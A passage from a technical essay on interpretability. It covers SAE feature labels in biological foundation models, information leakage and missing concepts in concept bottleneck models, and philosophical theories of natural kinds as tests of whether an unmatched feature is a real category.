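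The labels more likely reflect co-expression, meaning that the genes tend to be active in the same cells. Genes under the same transcription factor are often co-expressed, but so are many genes that share no regulator, so a feature for co-expressed genes is an overlapping match for "targets of this factor". A biologist who trusted such a label might expect the feature to predict the effects of blocking the factor, but the test found no sign of this for 45 of the 48 factors.

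A follow-up study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), supports this reading. Kendiukhov switched off features in early layers and recorded which later features changed. In both models, about 53 percent of the links between annotated features joined features that shared a database term. Kendiukhov also turned the Geneformer links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared them with CRISPRi data. Of these predictions, 56.4 percent had the right direction, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predicted and measured effect sizes had a correlation of only 0.038.

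The follow-up also shows how much the interpretation of a link depends on the names given to its features. It describes a link from "DNA Repair" to "DNA Damage Response" as a known sequence of biological events. The first feature in that link is number 3717 in Geneformer's first layer, which the atlas lists as "Cell cycle (G2/M)", a stage before cell division. Both names can be defensible, because the two linked features share 113 database terms. But with the atlas's name, it is much less natural to interpret the link as DNA repair leading to a damage response.

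### Evo 2's prophage feature as a detector

A prophage is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, reported that SAE feature 19746 is associated with prophages. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature as a prophage detector on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages.

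They scored detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With *h* hits, *a* false alarms, *m* misses and *t* cases where the detector is correctly silent, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{h\,t - a\,m}{\sqrt{(h+a)(h+m)(t+a)(t+m)}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that performs at chance. Unlike F1, it also counts the cases where the detector is correctly inactive, and a detector that is always active scores 0 despite its perfect recall.

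The feature had an average MCC of 0.636. A small neural network that Lindsey and colleagues had trained to recognise viral DNA from Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a specialised tool that also searches for known viral genes, scored 0.794. If 40 of 1,000 stretches of DNA belonged to prophages, a detector that was active on 26 of those 40 and on 14 other stretches would score 0.635, about the same as the feature. About a third of its detections would be wrong, and it would miss about a third of the prophage DNA.

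The average hides large differences between genomes. In some, the feature was active on the prophages and almost nowhere else. In others, it had a noisy background level of activity throughout, or was active in a few places unrelated to prophages. The match is therefore nearly exact in some genomes, but across the whole collection the feature and the concept only overlap. Someone who examined only the clean genomes could reasonably label the feature "prophage" and then get poor results on another species.

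The feature's score of 0.636 also depends on how its signal was processed. Lindsey and colleagues adjusted the signal for each genome's background level, smoothed it, joined nearby detections and dropped short ones. The same kind of processing raised the trained network's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They don't report the feature's score without processing, but its background level varies between genomes, so a single fixed cutoff would probably do worse.

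There are two proposed explanations for feature 19746's uneven results. Evo 2 may have seen too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, since much of its training data came from organisms with more complex cells. Or it may represent prophages with several interacting components, of which this feature is only one. Testing groups of features on the genomes where feature 19746 fails would help distinguish between these explanations. If a group worked well there, the model would contain the information, and the single feature would be a narrower or overlapping part of it.

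The reference labels are uncertain too. Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of the DNA models in their benchmark and reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but the experts had not marked. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest showed only weak viral signs or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which can move between bacteria and often share genes with prophages. They did not sort the feature's own false alarms in this way, so it is unclear how many are unmarked prophages and how many are other mobile DNA that the feature also responds to.

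## What happens when a model must reason in an incomplete vocabulary

Feature labeling starts from a finished model and looks for human concepts in it, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) must reach its answers through a vocabulary that its builders chose before training. Every unit in the bottleneck has a name from the start, so the builders won't find an unmatched feature that would show them the vocabulary is too small. If the concepts don't determine the answer, the model tends to learn to encode the missing information in the named units.

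### How training pushes extra information into a slot

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train a CBM's concept scorer, *g*, and its final step, *f*, which predicts the answer from the scores. In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concept labels and *f* learns from the true labels, so *f* never sees a score from *g* until the model is in use. In *sequential* training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its scores. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising

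$$\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}\big(g(x),c\big) + L_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big),$$

where *c* stands for the true concept labels, *y* for the true answer, and λ sets how heavily concept errors count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with meaningless names on some of its numbers.

Suppose a jointly trained CBM has to tell four equally common bird species apart, and its vocabulary contains only "striped belly".

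| Species | Striped belly | Notched tail (not in the vocabulary) | Score in the "striped belly" slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 0.05 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.10 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

Someone who knows only whether the belly is striped can narrow the species down to two and guess correctly half the time. But the slot holds a number, and its second decimal place can carry other information. With the scores in the table, *f* can identify all four species. The concept accuracy is still perfect, because every striped belly scores above 0.5 and every plain one below. Researchers call the extra information in the slot *leakage*.

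Joint training with a small λ encourages leakage most, because leakage lowers the answer loss a lot and raises the weighted concept loss only a little. Independent training does not reward leakage. Sequential training falls between the two because *g* is not trained to encode the species, but *f* can still learn to use any other information in the scores.

Leakage can occur even with a complete vocabulary. The 2025 paper lists an unsuitable final step as another cause. For example, if a species is identified by having exactly one of two marks, no weighted sum of the two scores can express that rule, so a jointly trained model predicts the species better by putting the result directly into the slots.

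### Leakage about the answer and leakage between concepts

The formal definitions use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *H*(*B*) is the uncertainty about *B* in bits, and *H*(*B* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known, then the mutual information is *I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*B*) − *H*(*B* | *A*).

Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the content of its slot, and *Y* the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the two kinds of leakage as

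$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y), \qquad \text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j) \ \text{ for } j\neq i.$$

Identifying one of the four species takes 2 bits. The true concept "striped belly" supplies 1 bit and the slot supplies 2, so the task leakage is 1 bit. Notched tails are equally common among striped and plain birds, so the true concept gives no information about the tail, while the slot gives 1 bit. If "notched tail" were a second concept in the vocabulary, that bit would also count as inter-concept leakage.

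Inter-concept leakage gives a model a backup. If the tail slot is wrong, the belly slot still contains the right value for the tail. The 2025 paper found that task leakage usually does more to make a model hard to interpret, but its medical example involves leakage between two concepts. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. Doctors define and assess them separately, but the two are correlated, so a slot for grade may also encode stage.

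In practice, slots hold continuous values, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. Concept embedding models store a vector for each concept, which can hold much more extra information than a single score. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models under all the settings they tried.

### Two tests for leakage

One test asks whether the model is more accurate than its concepts allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the surplus

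$$\Lambda = \max\big(A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{true concepts}},\,0\big),$$

where *A*true concepts is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts and nothing else. If that predictor gets 80 percent right and the CBM gets 88 percent, the concepts can't account for 8 of the CBM's points.

The surplus is a minimum for the amount of leakage, because the CBM also makes mistakes about the concepts. Its scores, rounded to yes or no, might support an accuracy of only 75 percent, in which case leakage would account for 13 points. For the same reason, a CBM with an accuracy of 78 percent could leak without any surplus. That minimum can itself be too high, because nobody knows the best possible predictor exactly. Kalampalikis and colleagues estimate it with a linear classifier trained on the true concepts. If the real rule is not linear, their estimate is too low and the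 surplus too high.

They found a large surplus on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Their vocabulary of eight concepts included "clothes" and "tops" but nothing to distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt. The true concepts allowed 60.0 percent accuracy, but a jointly trained CBM reached 91.2 percent. Adding three concepts about the season raised these figures to 100 percent and 92.0 percent. The CBM was almost equally accurate with both vocabularies, so one could not tell from its accuracy that the smaller one was incomplete.

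The other test is to retrain the model after giving each photograph the concept labels of another photograph, picked at random, while leaving the species labels unchanged. The label "striped belly" then no longer indicates whether the animal has a striped belly, so a model that relies on the concepts should do little better than chance. If its accuracy falls only from 88 to 85 percent, the slots can encode the species regardless of which concepts they are named after.

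A model can do this at almost no cost. Suppose 30 percent of the shuffled labels are positive. The best concept score is then 0.30 for every photograph, and a score of 0.30 + δ raises the average concept loss by about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\times 0.3\times 0.7}.$$

For δ = 0.01, this is 0.00024, compared with a loss of 0.61. The final step can weight such tiny differences heavily and use them to identify the species. If the model instead rounds its scores to 0 or 1, every slot becomes 0 and the information is lost.

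The tester has to shuffle labels between photographs rather than between species. In the usual bird data, all photographs of a species share one list of attributes. If the tester swapped these lists between species, each list would still identify one species, and a model could learn the new lists as codes without any leakage. High accuracy on properly shuffled labels shows that the slots can carry the answer without meaningful labels. The model trained on real labels may have leaked less, because those labels already give it useful information.

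### Why a true correction can make the answer worse

Suppose the CBM in the four-species example is given a photograph of a bird of species 3, scores its belly at 0.90 and classifies the species correctly. A user looks at the photograph and confirms that the belly is striped. The software must then convert this "yes" into a score. Many CBMs store scores in a form in which a probability of exactly 1 would be infinite. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that the usual workaround is to enter the 95th percentile of the slot's values. Here that is 0.95, which the final step classifies as species 4, so the user's accurate confirmation changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

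In the Fashion-MNIST test, the CBM's accuracy fell as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more concepts, until it reached about 60 percent, the most that the true concepts allow. The corrections had overwritten information that the concept scores contained about the garment.

Parisini and colleagues use a related score. They take the accuracy of a separate final step trained on the true concepts and subtract the CBM's accuracy after every concept is set to its true value. In the Fashion-MNIST case both accuracies are about 60 percent, so this score would be close to zero despite a surplus of 31 points. The score detects a final step that predicts poorly from true concepts, as in the four-species example, but it can miss leakage that disappears when the concepts are corrected. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

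A *label-free* CBM gets its concept list from a language model and learns its scores from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports that the accuracy of one such model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 86.7 to 77.8 percent after 50 corrections in random order. Accuracy rose from 86.8 to 89.3 percent for a CBM that passes only yes-or-no concepts to its final step.

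Leakage may explain only part of this difference. The "true" values came from CLIP rather than from people, and a label-free CBM's continuous scores have no natural value for "present". In the same experiments, models with yes-or-no concepts also lost accuracy once Park had corrected nearly all of the 143 concepts. The 2025 paper treats a fall in accuracy as certain evidence of leakage, but Park's result suggests that it can have other causes, so a tester who sees a fall should check for leakage directly.

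### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also disturb the relations between the concepts that are present. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with someone who believes the world is flat and locates things by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But the world is really a sphere, and a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which the person doesn't expect because their vocabulary lacks the concept of depth.

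Depth is negatively related to both distances, since both shrink as the traveller descends. Two quantities that both shrink with depth should rise and fall together, yet on the surface they are opposed. Let *z*₁₂ be the similarity between the model's directions for two known concepts, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their similarities to an SAE feature. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

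With *z*₁₂ = −0.6, *s*₁ = −0.5 and *s*₂ = −0.4, the product *s*₁*s*₂ is +0.2. Its sign differs from that of *z*₁₂, and the strength of the frustration is 0.2. For each pair of known concepts, the method takes the strongest feature that meets the condition, then averages over all pairs.

This is only loosely a contradiction, since three quantities in ordinary data can all have correlations of −0.4 with one another. The sign condition means that the feature suggests one relation between the known concepts and their own directions show the opposite, which is a reason to look for a missing concept.

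Ordinary similarity treats every direction in activation space alike, including directions that have no effect on the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight directions by their effect on the task. They train a small network to predict the answer from the activations. For each case near its decision boundary, let *p* be the predicted probability and **g** the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation on the network's output before its conversion to a probability. The similarity of directions **q** and **d** becomes

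$$\frac{\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{d}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{q}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{d}}}, \qquad \mathbf{F} = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}.$$

The measure depends on the small network as well as on the concepts. If that network were linear, **g** would be the same everywhere and every similarity would be +1 or −1. The signs of *z*₁₂ and *s*₁*s*₂ would then always agree, so the method could never find frustration, no matter how incomplete the vocabulary was.

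A test of the method simulated a treasure hunt 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. The models received a noisy signal of 64 numbers and had to predict whether the treasure was within a fixed distance. They had access to the distances to the poles but not the depth. The average frustration was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p = 0.0054, or 0.0059 in the supplementary table). Ordinary similarity did not differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118).

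The flat Earth should have had no frustration, so a score of 0.126 means little without a comparison. Parisini and colleagues tried five definitions of "near the boundary" and kept the one that separated the two worlds most clearly, which makes the p-value look better than it should, though the round Earth scored higher than the flat Earth under all five.

In a second simulation they controlled how the missing concepts were related to the known ones. For this setting they derived the best accuracy that anyone can reach from the known concepts:

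$$A = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{known}}}{V_{\text{rest}}}}.$$

The answer depends on whether an underlying score is above zero. *V*known is the variance in the score that the known concepts can predict, and *V*rest is the remaining variance. If the two are equal, the limit is 75 percent. A limit of 80 percent, as in the surplus example, requires *V*known to be about 1.9 times *V*rest. A missing concept related to the known ones can raise or lower *V*known, while its independent part adds to *V*rest.

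Across 600 simulated datasets, an ordinary network was right about 94 percent of the time whether or not there was frustration. CBMs averaged 78.3 percent when the missing concepts were independent of the known ones, 71.8 percent when they were related without frustration, and 69.9 percent when they were frustrated. Frustration itself lowered CBM accuracy by about two points, compared with the 6.5-point drop that occurred when known and missing concepts were strongly related without it.

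Parisini and colleagues also ran tests on real data. For sarcasm in news headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment, which is associated with both. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. They trained one CBM without the missing concept and one with it, then measured the frustration between the two known concepts.

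| Task | Frustration without the third concept | Frustration with it | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The drop in frustration was barely significant in both tasks (p = 0.0488 each), and ordinary similarity again showed no difference. The gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). Each test compared only ten splits of one dataset, and the splits share most of their training data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers also chose concept triples they already knew were frustrated. They have not yet shown that the method can lead someone to a missing concept nobody had in mind.

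### Four remedies and their costs

Developers can put the missing information in a separate channel, block it, show users what each slot responds to, or extend the vocabulary.

A *side channel* is a second path from the picture to the answer that bypasses the concepts, so the named slots no longer have to encode information that the vocabulary lacks. On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, a model that Kalampalikis and colleagues designed to avoid leakage was right 57.1 percent of the time without a side channel and 92.4 percent with one. But the answer can come to depend on the side channel alone, in which case correcting a concept has no effect.

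To limit this, they switch the side channel off at random during training. They then measure the concepts' share of the model's predictive power:

$$\text{CCI} = \frac{\phi_{\text{concepts}}}{\phi_{\text{concepts}}+\phi_{\text{side}}}.$$

Each φ is a Shapley value, the average of what a channel contributes alone and what it adds to the other channel. The remaining share, 1 − CCI, is close to what an auditor would call the unmatched mass by effect. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a CCI above 0.5 and found that switching the channel off 80 percent of the time was a good default. On the bird data, that rate kept the CCI above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. When they switched the channel off 10 percent of the time, the CCI fell below 0.5 once they had removed about 40 percent of the concepts.

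At a CCI of 0.51, almost half of the predictive power is still attributed to a side channel that nobody can interpret. Accuracy is also no longer a reliable sign of missing concepts, since it hardly changed on the bird data until more than 55 percent of them were missing. A side channel can legitimately raise accuracy above what the concepts allow, so a tester has to switch it off before computing the surplus.

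Tighter bottlenecks keep out information that the vocabulary lacks. The simplest kind rounds each score to yes or no. Almudévar and colleagues instead pull each slot towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and add random noise that hides small differences. They measure what still leaks using properties they left out of the vocabulary. The leakage columns show how much of the uncertainty about these properties the slots remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. MPI3D is a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, and the task is to name the object's shape.

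| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strict penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

How much accuracy a model loses without leakage depends on how much the vocabulary lacks. The MPI3D concepts contain little information about shape, so a model without leakage can barely do the task. The bird attributes that remained in the vocabulary probably still identify most species, so accuracy depended less on leakage. On CIFAR-10, even the strict penalty reduced leakage only to 17.6 percent, from 18.5 percent in the ordinary CBM.

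The ordinary CBM's slots also held some information that was useless for the task, such as the object's vertical position in MPI3D, so pressure to get the answer right is not the only source of leakage. Nothing in ordinary CBM training makes a slot drop information it doesn't need. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, because it came from information outside the concepts. That is a fair account of its source, but the loss still matters to someone who needs the right answer.

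Some of the drawbacks of yes-or-no concepts are avoidable. Park groups pictures by typical combinations of concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the others. After five corrections, Park's model named 96.9 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 76.8 percent for an ordinary CBM with yes-or-no concepts. But Park used all 112 bird attributes, which fully determine the species in this dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when concepts are missing.

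Another problem is that a user who sees "striped belly: 0.94" can't tell what the score is based on. Prototype-grounded concept models address this by comparing parts of the picture with stored example parts, called prototypes, to compute each concept score, and then showing the user the prototypes behind it. If the score for "striped belly" came from the bird's head, the prototype would show a head, and the user could remove that prototype.

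Someone still has to review the prototypes, and a set that looks good can be too narrow, with striped bellies from only one species. A picture's similarity to a prototype is also a continuous number, so its decimals can leak information like those of any other score. Prototypes also don't supply the missing concept, so even a perfect set of striped bellies would not separate species 3 from species 4.

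Adding the missing concept solves that problem, as the three season concepts did for Fashion-MNIST, but it is the most laborious remedy because people have to label the new concept in the training pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that builders can rarely tell in advance which concepts a task will need. Language models can propose concepts with little human effort, but the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words, so someone has to coin a word where none exists.

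### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it. When the vocabulary is incomplete, as it usually is in practice, a CBM without leakage loses accuracy that users want. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained CBM classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly, and a hybrid CBM with 500 additional unlabelled slots classified 73.3 percent correctly.

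Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Split the content of the slots into a part *C̄*, which corrections change, and a residual part *R*, which they leave alone. Under *sufficiency*, *R* contains everything in the picture that bears on the answer and that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

Under *localization*, the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would, given everything else in the slots:

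$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers after every concept is set to its true value. This teaches the final step to combine true concepts with the residual. Corrections improved the large hybrid CBM's answers when it was trained with this loss, but hardly affected them otherwise.

The hybrid CBM also looked interpretable by common measures. It recognised the concepts about as well as the independent CBM did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and the two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two training runs of the independent CBM shared 4.45. A hybrid CBM trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

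These measures don't settle the matter. Parisini and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that concept accuracy and good responses to corrections can't rule out leakage, so a critic would expect a leaky model to pass them. The five largest weights are also a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The hybrid CBM's 26-point advantage came from information that none of the 22 concepts explains.

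Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete vocabulary, a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining a prediction with explaining why a bird belongs to its species. An incomplete vocabulary can't explain the species, but if a model uses only the concepts, they fully account for its prediction, even a wrong one, and a user can trace the error. The hybrid CBM loses this full account but gains accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a partial explanation of an accurate model, and a birdwatcher may well agree, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment by the tumour's grade may prefer a full explanation of a less accurate one. The defence also doesn't resolve the safety concerns that leaky models may rely on misleading shortcuts and that corrections may stop working on unfamiliar data.

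Part of the dispute is about what a reader can infer from a slot's name. In 2023, Emanuele Marconato, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso proposed a condition for a machine concept to mean what its human name means. They imagine a person who watches a machine's variable change and has to name it. The name fits if the variable depends only on the human concept it names and its average value moves steadily in one direction as that concept increases. The "striped belly" score in the four-species example fails the first part because it also depends on the tail.

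Benign leakage is a weaker requirement. Suppose the residual also records whether the tail is notched. Given the residual, the "striped belly" score adds only information about the belly, so localization holds even though the score still varies with the tail. A user could correct the score by overwriting it, because the residual would keep the tail information. But an auditor would be wrong to take the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 as a fact about the belly.

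## Deciding whether an unmatched feature is a real category

Someone who wants to add missing concepts to a vocabulary could start with the features that match nothing in it. Some of these may be worth naming, but others may be by-products of the photographs, the network or the SAE, and naming them would make them look like real categories.

Suppose feature 902 in the bird classifier's SAE is active on 60 of 5,000 photographs. The birds in these photographs belong to several species, but all have faint, evenly spaced bands on their tails. No attribute in the list matches the feature better than chance. Switching the feature off changes the predicted species for 20 of the 60 photographs, usually to a wrong one. The feature is about as useful on new photographs from the same collection.

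The bands could be growth bars, the pairs of light and dark bands that a feather forms at roughly one pair a day. In a young bird all the tail feathers grow at once, so the bars line up across the tail, and the classifier could use them to tell a young bird of one species from a similar adult of another. The vocabulary would then be missing a concept that ornithologists already have a word for. If nobody had noticed growth bars before, the feature would be a discovery. But the bands could also be moiré, false stripes that are not on the bird but appear in the photo when a fine pattern, such as the barbs of a feather, meets the regular grid of the camera's sensor. Moiré might still help to predict the species, because some birds have finer barbs than others.

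Whether a category is real depends partly on what makes any category real, which philosophers call the problem of natural kinds. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) contrasts these kinds with arbitrary classes such as "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are round and green but have nothing else in common. Many philosophers also count social kinds and artefacts, such as money and canoes, as natural kinds, so "natural" does not mean "found in nature".

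Slater (*Natural Kindness*, 2015) questions the common presumption that a realist must settle what natural kinds are in general before judging any particular category. A mapper can avoid it by asking what evidence about feature 902 would be relevant under each theory.

### Similarity and the problem of grue

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why good results on 5,000 photographs don't settle what the feature picks out. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the emeralds they find after *t* to be green. Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that "grue" can't be ruled out for mentioning a time, because one can also define "green" as grue before *t* and "bleen" (blue before *t* or green after it) afterwards. Goodman concluded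 that "green" is preferable only because it is entrenched in the way people classify things.

Feature 902 has the same problem. Its candidate labels include "banded tail" and "banded tail in this collection, blurred background in any other". Both have identical precision and recall on the 5,000 photographs, so no score from those photographs can distinguish them. To distinguish them, a mapper needs photographs from other cameras, places and years, and even those leave further cases untested.

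In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine offered an evolutionary reason to trust some categories. People find green things alike because ancestors who grouped things in useful ways were more likely to survive. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes how this inborn sense of similarity gives way to "a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses". So it would matter little to Quine that people don't find the 60 tails alike at first glance. He would accept the category if it appeared in well-tested hypotheses, for example about the age of birds.

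Training is somewhat like natural selection, since it keeps features that help the classifier. But it rewarded only correct species names on one collection of pictures, a much narrower test than survival. Freiesleben also infers that if networks trained only to predict arrive at human concepts, people may have acquired theirs by solving prediction tasks too, without an inborn ability to find natural kinds. This inference is weak for a bird classifier, because people supplied the species labels and so passed on some of their own categories.

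### Hidden essences

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a natural kind has a hidden nature, which people can refer to before they know what it is. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. On this view it is not water, even if nobody can tell the difference. Kripke's examples include gold, which is the element with atomic number 79 whatever its colour. Khalidi describes an essence as a property shared by all members of a kind and nothing else, usually internal and microscopic.

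An essentialist would ask whether one underlying property explains the bands in all 60 photographs. If 40 showed growth bars and 20 showed moiré, the feature would resemble jade, Putnam's example of one name for two different minerals. The mapper should then split the category, however alike the pictures look. This advice is useful when interpreting image models, because they receive only pixels and can easily group things that look the same for different reasons.

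Essentialism is too strict as a general theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that species evolve, which makes it hard to say when a new one begins, and that philosophers of chemistry question whether microscopic structure alone defines even chemical kinds. Everyday categories fit the theory poorly too. Khalidi reports an experiment by Malt (1994) in which people's beliefs about how much H₂O a liquid contains did not match whether they called it water. They counted sewer water as water but not tea, although they believed that tea was almost entirely H₂O and that sewer water contained much less.

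An essentialist can reply that Malt studied how people use the word "water", which is a separate question from what water is. This may defend the theory for water, but it doesn't help with "young bird", a category that ornithologists use constantly and that has no chemical formula.

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

In Richard Boyd's account, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, but no single property is required for membership. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this account to medicine. The mechanism of a disease explains why certain symptoms, laboratory findings, responses to treatment and outcomes go together, so a patient can lack one of the usual symptoms and still have the disease.

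If feature 902 is a real category on Boyd's account, its birds should tend to share properties that the feature does not detect. If the bands are growth bars, for example, the birds should tend to have loose body feathers and to appear in photographs taken soon after the breeding season. Suppose only 10 percent of the birds in the collection are young, so that a random 60 would include about six, but an expert who can't see the tails judges 45 of the feature's 60 birds to be young. This result and a mechanism, the simultaneous growth of the tail feathers, would together be good evidence for a real category, and the other 15 birds would not refute it.

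Requiring independent properties also guards against circular definitions. Khalidi describes the same risk in psychology. If "intelligence" means whatever an IQ test measures, the test can never be wrong, but calling someone intelligent adds nothing to reporting their score. Likewise, a new concept defined as "whatever activates feature 902" matches the feature perfectly, but only because the mapper defined it that way.

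But moiré also passes Boyd's test, as a real kind of photographic effect. Photographs with moiré tend to share sharp focus, fine feather detail and certain combinations of camera and distance, and optics explains why. Boyd's account doesn't specify which mechanisms matter to a given vocabulary, so the mapper has to decide whether the vocabulary is meant to classify birds or photographs.

### Many classifications, and the role of convention

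John Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that many classifications of the same things are equally real, even when they cut across one another. An evolutionary biologist may group plants by descent and a cook by flavour, and neither grouping is the only correct one. Khalidi notes that there may then be more natural kinds than human categories can capture. If so, we should expect unmatched features. The category "birds with aligned growth bars" cuts across species, but on Dupré's view that doesn't count against its being real. The evidence to look for is whether researchers in some line of inquiry can learn something further from the category.

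Critics worry that this view counts almost anything as a real category. A pluralist can answer that "round and green things" still doesn't qualify, because we can't infer anything else about an object from knowing that it is round and green. Moiré again qualifies, though, because camera engineers can learn from it.

Conventionalists hold that people draw the boundaries between categories, so the evidence for a new category is that its term would be useful and that people could agree on how to apply it. Khalidi warns against equating conventional categories with arbitrary ones. "Married person" depends on a society's conventions, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Conventionalists find it harder to explain why some categories predict so much more than others. If feature 902 turned out to predict a bird's age,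 convention could not explain that success, because nobody had a convention about these 60 photographs.

Some recent accounts combine human purposes with constraints from the world. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, argues that natural kinds are the categories that would serve us and a wide range of other agents. Comparing different models can provide some evidence of whether a category does this. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2019), in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, object that most theories fail to reflect how successful sciences actually classify. They ask that a category both serve the purpose of its classification and have a basis in the world. A reply, *Philosophy without natural kinds*, finds their approach fruitful for studying scientific classification but recommends abandoning a general definition of "natural kind". Brigandt, in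 *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, also drops the general definition and studies each kind together with the human aims behind it, including ethical and environmental ones. Researchers surveying breeding success, for instance, have a reason to record growth bars that someone writing a simple species guide may not have.

The theories differ most when a single finding is put to all of them:

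| Account | If the bands are growth bars | If the bands are moiré |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Real once it figures in well-tested hypotheses about birds | Belongs in optics |
| Kripke and Putnam | Doubtful, unless young birds share one hidden nature | Not a kind of bird |
| Boyd | Real, because feather growth links the signs of youth | A kind of photographic effect |
| Dupré | Real, alongside species | Real for people who study cameras |
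| Conventionalism | Worth naming if ornithologists find it useful | Worth naming if photographers do |

None of them can give a verdict before somebody finds out what causes the bands.

### Concepts or universals in medical vocabularies

People who build medical vocabularies have argued over a practical version of this question. In 1998 James Cimino, a physician and informatics researcher, published a list of requirements for such vocabularies. These included giving each term a single definite meaning and avoiding residual terms, such as the "not elsewhere classified" codes in ICD-10.

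The philosopher Barry Smith objected in *From Concepts to Clinical Reality* (2006) that concepts tie a term to what people mean rather than to anything in the patient. Smith wanted terms to name *universals*, the general types in reality of which particular tumours, organs and operations are instances. A vocabulary could then be wrong about the world, and research could correct it.

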